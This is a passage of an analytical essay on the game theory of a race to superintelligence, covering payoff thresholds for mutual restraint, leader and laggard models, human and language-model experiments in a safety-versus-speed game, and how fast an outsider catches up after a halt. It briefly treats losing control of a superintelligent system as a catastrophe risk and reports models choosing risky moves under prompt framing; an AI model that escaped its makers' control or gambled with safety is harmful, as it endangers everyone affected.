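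| 50% | 100% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The essay's main example, with D = 9W and a danger of exactly 10 per cent, is less encouraging than it sounds because restraint requires complete certainty that the rival will hold back too. The same calculation for the RAND example gives a required trust of 1.2/c, which is 60 per cent when c = 2.

The essay also points out that a higher cost of losing never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, since the cost of losing doesn't enter the comparison between T and C. It does raise the trust that restraint requires. If losing costs L instead of W, the condition becomes

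q ≥ (1 − p)(W + L)/[2pD + (1 − p)(L − W)].

With p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, the required trust rises from 44 per cent at L = W to 62 per cent at L = 3W, and to 80 per cent if defeat is as bad as the catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind permanently is therefore a reason to demand strong assurances, even where it doesn't make an agreement impossible.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) put more weight on the dangers of winning. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes the race self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could override their own country's checks and balances. A state that cares most about its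 survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds such a system, and build one only if it expects a rival to do so.

They illustrate this with payoffs of C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, for which a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. They write that verification "could be far from perfect". But another example in their paper requires far more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese superiority as bad as a loss of control. It builds, because building carries the smaller risk. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would stop too.

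Racing alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint in the first example and nine-tenths as much in the second. So the claim that modest verification is enough holds only if the added risks of war and domestic upheaval are very large. A state that worries only about losing control, and puts that risk at 10 per cent, would need very good evidence of its rival's restraint.

### An outsider that is already racing

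If the coalition knows that an outsider is racing and will not stop, q is zero, which is below every threshold in the table. At p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, holding back is worth −2.6W to the coalition and racing is worth −1.8W. Racing is then the better choice in the assurance game, just as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. Showing that the AI race is an assurance game strengthens the case for an agreement that includes the outsider, but gives no reason to keep to a halt while a determined outsider keeps racing.

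Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a formal case for racing on this point. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes almost everything, and a failure ruins both. A player that waits still risks ruin if its rival's system fails, and domination if it works. The loss from ruin is the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected value is negative. The region grows as the loss from ruin increases, because a larger loss lowers the expected value of deploying without giving either player more reason to wait.

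Tan's result is compatible with the RAND model because Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The cancellation also appears in the right-hand column of the RAND table, where c reduces both payoffs equally. Tan's claim that a greater danger doesn't deter racing therefore applies to a race that is under way. It doesn't show that two countries would start one if each expected the other to hold back.

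Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They regard such certainty as unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects its rival's. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race and may persuade it that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that holds back can still offer cooperation or try deterrence.

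The essay's payoffs show how much this influence could matter. Suppose racing would certainly provoke the rival to race too, while holding back leaves a probability q that the rival also holds back. At p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, racing is worth −1.8W and holding back is worth −2.6W(1 − q). Restraint becomes the better choice at a q of about 31 per cent instead of 44 per cent. The influence lowers the required probability but doesn't eliminate it, and racing is still the better response to a rival that nobody can influence.

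Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of staff between countries and the open publication of many leading models. That judgement needs revisiting. Statements like President Trump's remark in September 2026 that the race has no second place lower a rival's estimate of q.

### What winning is worth

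Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revise them in three steps. In the letters used here, the steps are:

| After taking account of | T | C | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's supporters | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| The dangers of a mutual race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubts that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | on the boundary |
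| The benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | assurance game |

They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the order shows which arguments matter. Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change the game, because a developer tempted to race alone compares T with C. The game changes only when T falls or C rises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T because they doubt that victory would be decisive. A lone racer's chance of losing control would be another reason to lower it.

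Their first doubt is about how large a lead domination requires. A state with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 AI but not one only slightly behind. Large leads may be hard to build if returns to computing power and data diminish. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A state facing permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

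An obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make a loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI hasn't won anything. They don't claim to have settled the matter, since AI might, for example, improve the leader's defences or make algorithms so efficient that the lead keeps growing.

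If victory is less than decisive, W is smaller and losing does less harm. Halving W while D stays the same lowers the threshold in the 10 per cent case to about 5 per cent. Restraint also requires less trust, because a follower that could recover from second place has less to fear from a broken agreement.

A leader may also value victory much more than *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes. One reader objected that winning could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values, which might be a larger gain than extinction is a loss. The reader added that an individual decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The author thought that heads of AI companies might well take this into account, but that most government decision-makers don't. If W is twice D, the threshold rises to 67 per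 cent.

Leaders who think the danger is tiny, and who wouldn't much mind losing the race, may not want an agreement. If losing carries no penalty and D = 9W, a mutual race is better than mutual restraint whenever p is below about 5 per cent, which makes this a deadlock game. Roussel and colleagues use "preemption" for a wider set of cases in which a race is the only stable outcome, and note that the prisoner's dilemma is only one of them.

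### When the parties disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and name differing perceptions as a limitation. When perceptions differ, the less worried country can decide the outcome. Suppose the United States puts the danger at 20 per cent and China puts it at 5 per cent, with D = 9W for both. The United States would hold back if it trusted China to do the same. By its own estimate, China would gain 0.5W by racing alone and would also do better by racing if the United States raced. China therefore races, and the United States, knowing that it will, races too.

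Both would still prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. China expects −0.45W from a mutual race and 0 from mutual restraint. A penalty of more than 0.5W for racing, or a reward of that size for holding back, would make restraint China's best response to American restraint. Evidence that raised China's estimate above 10 per cent would have the same effect without any penalty.

Two worried sides can still end up racing if one doubts that the other is worried. If the United States sees only a 40 per cent chance that China is worried enough to hold back, its trust that China will do so can't exceed 40 per cent. That is below the 44 per cent it needs, so it will race even if China in fact shares its estimate of the risk. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks as well as a way to verify commitments.

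Public statements provide some of that knowledge, mostly about companies. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, Sam Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. The essay concludes that cooperation should be possible by the company heads' own standards, but the statements do not establish this. "Not zero" could mean 1 per cent, which meets the threshold only if a catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as victory is good. Even a firm estimate of 10 per cent does not show how much the person giving it values winning.

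### When a second developer adds to the danger

The models so far assume that joining a race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. In the RAND model, one accelerating country causes the whole cost c, and a second adds nothing. In the essay, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, because the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one. If joining does make a catastrophe more likely, restraint can be the best response even to an outsider that is certain to race.

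Let p be the chance of catastrophe when one side builds and P the chance when both race. Racing against a racer is now worth −PD, while holding back is still worth −(1 − p)W − pD. Holding back is better if

(P − p)D > (1 − p)W.

With p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, this requires P above about 29 per cent. If each side builds its own system and each system independently has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, P is 36 per cent. The coalition then gets −2.6W by holding back and −3.24W by racing. It also prefers restraint when the outsider holds back, so restraint is dominant, as in the harmony game. In a discussion of the essay, its author agreed that this could happen over the whole upper range of p.

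Abraham and colleagues mention a similar change as a possible extension of their model. Suppose one accelerating country lowers everyone's payoff by 2, and two lower it by 4. A country whose rival accelerates then does better by staying at baseline (3.8) than by accelerating too (3). The shared danger no longer cancels out when the country compares its two options, which also undermines Tan's argument for joining a race.

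Competition could raise P even if the loser never finishes its system, because rivals cut precautions to stay ahead. In that case, a lone developer might be fairly safe. If D = 9W and P is 5 per cent with one developer and 30 per cent with two, racing alone is worth 0.5W, which is more than mutual restraint. Joining a rival's race is worth −2.7W, while staying out is worth −1.4W. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to be the only one racing. The coalition would hold back if it were convinced that the outsider was committed to racing, so the outsider would have a strong reason to appear committed.

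A second developer adds an uncertain amount of danger. Two systems built with the same methods may fail for the same reason, so their risks would not be independent. The winner might also shut down the loser's project before it produces a dangerous system. That is more plausible if winning brings a decisive advantage, which also makes winning most tempting. If the advantage is smaller, the loser is more likely to finish a dangerous system, and developers have less to gain from racing.

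## Leaders, laggards and who can afford to stop

In most of the games in the previous section, both sides have the same chance of winning. In a partial halt, the coalition will often be ahead and the outsider behind, so they lose different amounts by stopping. Roussel and colleagues work out separate conditions for a leader and a laggard. In one range of conditions, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and neither would gain by changing its choice.

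### How a lead enters the model

Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

- the capability gap Δ, which is 0 when the states are level;
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (a safe loss is as good as a safe win) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost C of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which falls on both states (in the earlier tables of games, C stood for mutual restraint);
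- the uncertainty σ, which determines how easily luck can overturn the gap.

As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. A state that pauses has a safety level of s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins, it loses control of its system with a probability of 15 per cent. In return, racing adds 0.15 to its effective capability. The leader wins with probability

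1/(1 + e<sup>−x/σ</sup>),

where x is the leader's effective lead. If both states make the same choice, x = Δ. If only the leader races, x = Δ + 0.15, and if only the laggard races, x = Δ − 0.15. This is the formula for luck that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used, with their decisiveness m equal to 1/σ.

With a gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states do the same thing, 97 per cent if it races alone and 62 per cent if only the laggard races.

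If the laggard pauses, the leader expects 0.88 from pausing too and 0.97 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. Racing gives it at most 0.83, so it pauses even if C is 0. The leader is already likely to win, and racing would add only nine percentage points to its chance of winning, which doesn't justify a 15 per cent risk of ruining the victory.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Pausing is the best response to a pausing rival if

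C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>)q − 1,

and to a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e<sup>0.15/σ</sup> − 1)q − 1.

For the leader q is 0.12, and for the laggard it is 0.88, which gives four thresholds:

| | Pauses against a pausing rival if | Pauses against a racing rival if |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | C is anything (threshold −0.38) | C is above 1.35 |
| **Laggard** | C is above 3.56 | C is above 16.4 |

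The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because it gains more from racing. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If the leader races, pausing would leave the laggard with a 3 per cent chance of winning and remove little of the danger, since the leader's system would probably be the one built.

### When the leader stops and the laggard doesn't

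Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. These are the payoffs at C = 2, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The upper right cell is the only equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". The leader would much prefer the laggard to pause as well, but racing in reply would lower the leader's payoff from 0.51 to 0.45. Its restraint also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent if both race to about 6 per cent if only the laggard does, because the laggard wins only 38 per cent of the time.

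When C is below 1.35, the same two states both race, which is called preemption. When C is above 3.56, both pause. This is the only equilibrium, because the leader's pause no longer depends on trust and the laggard's best response is to pause too. The laggard's threshold of 16.4 therefore has no effect on the outcome at this gap.

The remaining situation is the assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call a trust game, and it arises only when the states are closer together. If they are level, it occurs at every C from 1.6 to 8.9. As the gap grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause alone and the laggard less willing to join it, and at a gap of about 0.13 subversion replaces the trust game. The next table changes one input at a time from the main case.

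| Case | Leader pauses against a racing laggard above | Laggard pauses against a pausing leader above | Between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.35 | 3.56 | leader pauses, laggard races |
| Gap of 0.1 | 4.31 | 2.79 | trust game |
| Gap of 0.3 | any C | 3.93 | leader pauses, laggard races |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.57 | leader pauses, laggard races |
| W = 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.19 | leader pauses, laggard races |
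| Racing risk of 5% | 0.47 | 5.93 | leader pauses, laggard races |
| Racing risk of 30% | 4.31 | 1.79 | trust game |

A long lead lets the coalition stop alone, but it doesn't make the outsider stop too. If C is 3, a leader with a gap of 0.2 pauses while the laggard races. If the leader let the gap shrink to 0.1, a joint pause would become an equilibrium, but so would a joint race. Plan A, in which the leading companies give up much of their lead, would make this trade. Sharing the benefits of AI is less risky on these numbers. At C = 2, the laggard would pause if its own W fell below about 0.66 and the leader's didn't change, and the leader would still pause whatever the laggard did.

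### A pause that can still win

In Roussel and colleagues' model, "pausing" means developing superintelligence with maximum caution rather than halting, although they present the choice as a moratorium. A pausing leader still builds superintelligence first 62 per cent of the time against a racing laggard, and if both states pause, one of them builds it with no risk.

The leader in the original model accepts a unilateral pause because it remains the favourite. Suppose instead that pausing means stopping completely, so that a racing laggard is certain to win. With W = 1, the leader then expects −0.15C if it pauses and 0.75 − 0.15C if it races. Racing is better by 0.75 at every value of C, so the leader no longer pauses alone. The danger cancels out of the comparison, as it did in Tan's argument for racing.

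A joint halt could survive this change. A state that races against a halted rival would be sure to win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to both states, each would keep to the halt as long as C is above about 5.7 and it trusts the other to do the same. The gap then doesn't affect the temptation to break the halt, because even the laggard would win if it raced alone.

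Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which a leader stops completely while a follower races. In their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both hold back unless they are already too far above the threshold. This works because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower adds none until it draws level, and at that point it has its own reason to stop. A laggard that kept going past the leader would undo the arrangement. Roussel and colleagues' model has only one round, so it can't represent any of this, but they expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of its opponent. How long the pause might last depends on the follower's catch-up time,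 the months it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 per cent rather than derive it from the model. They base it on expert surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to catastrophic outcomes. But in the model the figure represents the danger that racing adds to a cautious programme, and a researcher who fears a catastrophe may not believe that caution would prevent it. The model also uses 0.15 for the speed gained by racing, and the last two rows of the table change both values together. A greater danger therefore comes with a bigger boost for the laggard, which the leader has to match, and this makes the leader less willing to pause alone.

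The parameter σ has a similar problem. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so someone always succeeds. In the formula, σ measures only how much luck affects who builds it first.

Nobody has measured C either. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see it as high, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause (over 30,000 signatures), a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the new government safety institutes. This evidence, mostly from the United States and its allies, suggests that estimates of C are rising but doesn't show how high they are. When the leader would pause anyway, the outcome depends on how the laggard sees the danger, which American polls don't measure.

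*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, claims only to refute the view that a moratorium is necessarily against a state's interest. It grants that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than cost from racing. In a comment on the essay, a reader questioned whether China is in this race, since its policy documents emphasize cheap, widely used models and industrial robots. If the reader is right, W is lower for China than for the United States, and China would pause at a lower C than the main case suggests.

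### An older race model with a chance of being caught

Experiments can test whether people who are behind take more risks. The two recent ones build on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Its players copy the strategies of others who are doing well instead of calculating a best response, and the model tracks which strategy spreads through the population.

Two developers race to reach AI supremacy. A safe developer needs W rounds to get there and pays a cost c in each one. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p. In each round the developers share the revenue b from their current products, and the first to finish takes a large prize B. An unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, and then earns nothing from that round.

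When the prize B is close and far larger than the revenue along the way, two safe developers split it after W rounds, each earning B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. They are better off being safe together if p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues find that when p is between the two, the population drifts into unsafe development although everyone would gain from safety. Their payoffs also imply that mutual safety is an equilibrium when p is above 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, developers are in an assurance game, and imitation still leads them to the worse equilibrium.

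The chance of being caught hardly matters when the prize is near, because exposure costs a developer one round of revenue but doesn't reduce its chance of winning the prize. It becomes important only in a long race, where developers depend on revenue from their current products. An inspection regime for a halt would have to threaten a developer's chance of winning the prize.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, whereas the earlier model assumed that every developer interacts with every other. Using a regular grid changed almost nothing. Networks with a few highly connected developers had much less unsafe behaviour, which suggests that a regulator could concentrate on those few. That is of little use when the two main players are the United States and China.

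### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into a game for pairs of online participants, with the same cost, revenue and speed but no chance of unsafe play being detected. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant acted as a company and saw their opponent's moves, progress and risk after every round. Each earned 1 point per round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

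The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Under these rules, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe expect 61 points each in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. If players could choose only between these two strategies, the low-risk game would be a deadlock and the other two would be assurance games. Restraint is harder to sustain when players can switch between moves, because someone who plays one unsafe move and then only safe ones against an always-safe player wins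 by half a step with very little risk.

The researchers also built an evolutionary version of the game with four strategies. At a standard setting, in which players strongly favour copying whoever earns more, it predicts unsafe moves 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 and 2 per cent when it is 90. The participants were far less sensitive to the danger. From the second round on, they chose unsafe moves 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent risk group and 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The model fits their behaviour best with much weaker imitation and more random changes of strategy. The difference between the low-risk group and each of the others is small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation). It is also uncertain, because the researchers added the low-risk group later, and 69 per cent of its members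 were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

The opponent's previous move mattered more. In the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand by having them choose one of six lotteries, did not predict their moves.

The weaker effect of position, which gives the paper its title, also depends on the previous round. After a round in which both players moved safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. After an unsafe move by the participant, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. Regressions without these interactions show no reliable effect of position, though their estimates point in the same direction. Unsafe moves also produce leads in this game, so reckless players tend to be ahead, which makes it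 hard to separate the effect of being behind from the kind of player who falls behind. A cleaner test would assign head starts at random.

### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models differed from each other far more than the human groups did:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
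|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models followed different policies, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe play fell from 100 to 54 per cent as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 per cent throughout. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but the gap in progress was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but with a different mix of playing styles.

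In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. When Pham and colleagues told the model that its executive liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and it played unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. They suspect that the leaders were ahead because they had played unsafe, a problem that also arose in the human experiment. Across models, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so one sentence in the prompt could matter more than anything in the rules.

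It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases and the expected payoff in 17 per cent. Anyone using language models to simulate rival governments would first need to check that the models understand the game, and then show that the results don't depend on how the prompt describes the players.

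### From participants to states

In the human experiment, people answered risky moves with risky moves, and raising their own maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent didn't make them more careful. If officials react similarly, a visible burst of development by an outsider could break a halt even where the payoffs favour patience, and warnings about the danger might change behaviour less than the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues imply.

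The participants' choices are weak evidence of how officials would act, however. The participants were anonymous, couldn't talk to each other or sign an agreement, and decided within two minutes for a prize of £2. A government has months to decide, has advisers and intelligence services, and answers to voters or a ruling party. Roussel and colleagues note that elections can pull a state away from its long-term interest, which no experiment with single players can capture.

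The danger in the experiment also falls only on the player who takes the risk, and someone who deliberately stays half a step behind is completely safe. A state that falls behind in a race to superintelligence would not be safe, because a catastrophe caused by the winner would reach it too. Players in these games also cannot stop, since even the safe move advances them by one step, just as the pausing states in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win. The experiments therefore test how carefully people race, but they don't show whether a leader would stand still while its rival caught up.

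## How long a halted coalition stays ahead

A coalition that halts with a six-month lead may stay ahead for longer than six months. A six-month lead means that the coalition was at the outsider's present level six months ago, and it is measured while both are developing. While the coalition advances, the outsider can learn from its papers, products and former staff. After a halt, the coalition produces little that is new, so the outsider must rely increasingly on its own research. Gan models this with a leader and a follower, corresponding here to the coalition and the outsider.

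### The catch-up formula

Let G be the capability gap. The outsider advances by its own research, at speed a, and by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading developer, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. Once the coalition has halted, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG. Own research closes the same amount every month, while diffusion closes a lot at first and less as the gap narrows. From a starting gap G₀, the gap after t months is

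G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e<sup>−δt</sup> − a/δ.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the outsider's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. At u = 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the outsider's progress.

Suppose the coalition's lead is six months, and call that gap 100 units. If the outsider was keeping pace before the halt, it was advancing at 100/6, or 16.7 units a month. With u = 3.9, 13.3 of those units come from diffusion and 3.4 from the outsider's own research, so δ is 0.133 per month and the catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

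| Months after the halt | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap left (units) | 100 | 59 | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Outsider's speed (units a month) | 16.7 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The outsider takes the full year to close the gap, but closes more than two thirds of it in the first six months.

Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression that contains only u, namely (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. It equals 1 when there is no diffusion and rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important. These are the catch-up times in months:

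| Share of the outsider's progress from diffusion | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 58% (u = 1.4) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 80% (u = 3.9) | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 94% (u = 15.8) | 12 | 18 | 24 |

More diffusion seems to help the coalition here only because each column holds the lead fixed. An outsider that needs a lot of diffusion to keep pace must have weak research of its own, so it closes the last part of the gap slowly.

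The catch-up time of about 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project and calculated how large u would have to be for both to hold. The required values are 15.8, 3.9 and 1.4 for leads of four, six and eight months. Nobody has measured u. If the true share of diffusion is lower than the model implies, a six-month lead could last little more than six months.

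### Slowing down without stopping

If the coalition keeps moving at speed v and the outsider's own research moves at speed a, the gap G changes by v − a − δG each month and approaches (v − a)/δ. The outsider never overtakes if v is at least a. If v is below a, the outsider eventually overtakes unless the coalition reaches its final goal first. Diffusion, the δG term, doesn't affect this condition because it falls to zero as the gap closes.

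In the example, the coalition can slow to 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of its former speed, without ever losing the lead. At a tenth of its former speed, it falls behind after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped completely.

A coalition can stay ahead and still lose most of the time it would have for a later halt. At half speed, the gap in the example shrinks towards 37 units. If the coalition then stopped, the outsider would catch up in less than seven months.

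Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. At full speed, a coalition uses half of its computing power for capability research. The coalition can stay ahead indefinitely by using as little as 0.86 per cent, although its lead shrinks almost to nothing. If it uses 0.5 per cent, the outsider overtakes it after about 20 months. If it uses 5 per cent, the outsider would always need at least 4.5 months to catch up.

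These shares are so low because Gan assumes a very weak outsider. At the same date and level of capability, the outsider's own research would run at 13 per cent of the coalition's full speed, as if it had 1.7 per cent of the coalition's computing power. The share the coalition needs grows with the square of the outsider's research speed, so if the outsider were twice as fast, the coalition would need about 3.4 per cent instead of 0.86 per cent.

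### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

The outsider may also pause at first, perhaps because it has signed an agreement, and restart later. While both sides pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but the outsider's stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the outsider's potential research speed doubles every year. It needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts at once, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarts after two years.

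The simple formula gives similar figures. Doubling a cuts the time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 5.1. The time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up outsiders' own research but not diffusion. The coalition also has less time in which discovering a breakout would be useful.

An outsider with more computing power than Gan's main case assumes would catch up sooner. In every row below, it starts six months behind.

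| Outsider's own research speed, relative to the coalition's | Share of progress from diffusion | Restarts at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

An outsider with as much computing power as the coalition needs less than six months to catch up, because the coalition made the same progress half a year earlier with half as many chips.

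A halted coalition can be overtaken and still win the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the outsider races from the start while the coalition waits for 36 months. The outsider overtakes, but the coalition restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the outsider has nobody left to learn from and moves at its own slow pace, though a stronger outsider could finish first. The danger in this simulation is that the coalition spends about two years in second place, which might be long enough for the outsider to use its advantage.

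### What lengthens the lead

Gan compares three ways of holding the outsider back:

| Measure | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Halve the growth of the outsider's research capacity | 13.3 |
| Cut the speed of its own research by 25% | 13.5 |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 |

Limits on chips would slow the outsider's research or its growth, and better security for algorithms would reduce diffusion. In the simple formula, a 25 per cent cut in either the outsider's own research or diffusion extends the coalition's time ahead from 12 months to a little under 14. The table shows a larger effect for diffusion because it halves diffusion but cuts research by only a quarter.

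Whether a small cut in an outsider's own research delays it more than an equal cut in diffusion depends on the outsider. Cutting its own research by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the coalition's lead to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. If the lead is four months and the catch-up time is 12, the research cut adds about 0.4 months and the diffusion cut about 0.8. If the lead is eight months and the catch-up time is still 12, the research cut adds about 0.8 months and the diffusion cut about 0.4.

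Slower chip growth adds little at first because it leaves the outsider's present speed unchanged, but it matters more in a long halt. If research capacity doubled every two years instead of every year, the simple formula implies that an outsider restarting after two years would need about eight months instead of five. A complete freeze on its computing power would keep this time from shrinking as the halt continued, though better algorithms could still speed up its research.

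Gan doesn't model what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work. Some plans for a halt would instead increase diffusion. Plan A, for example, would make all AI research public.

### How large the lead is now

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Both Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

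*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests only hacking skills and finds the same two models four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, from 2023 to the end of 2025.

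These measurements support Gan's assumption of a four-to-eight-month lead, but they can't confirm a catch-up time of 12 months, since no leader has halted. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model while American companies were releasing better ones that Z.ai could learn from. With a lead of four to seven months and a diffusion share between 58 and 94 per cent, the catch-up formula gives a catch-up time of six to 21 months.

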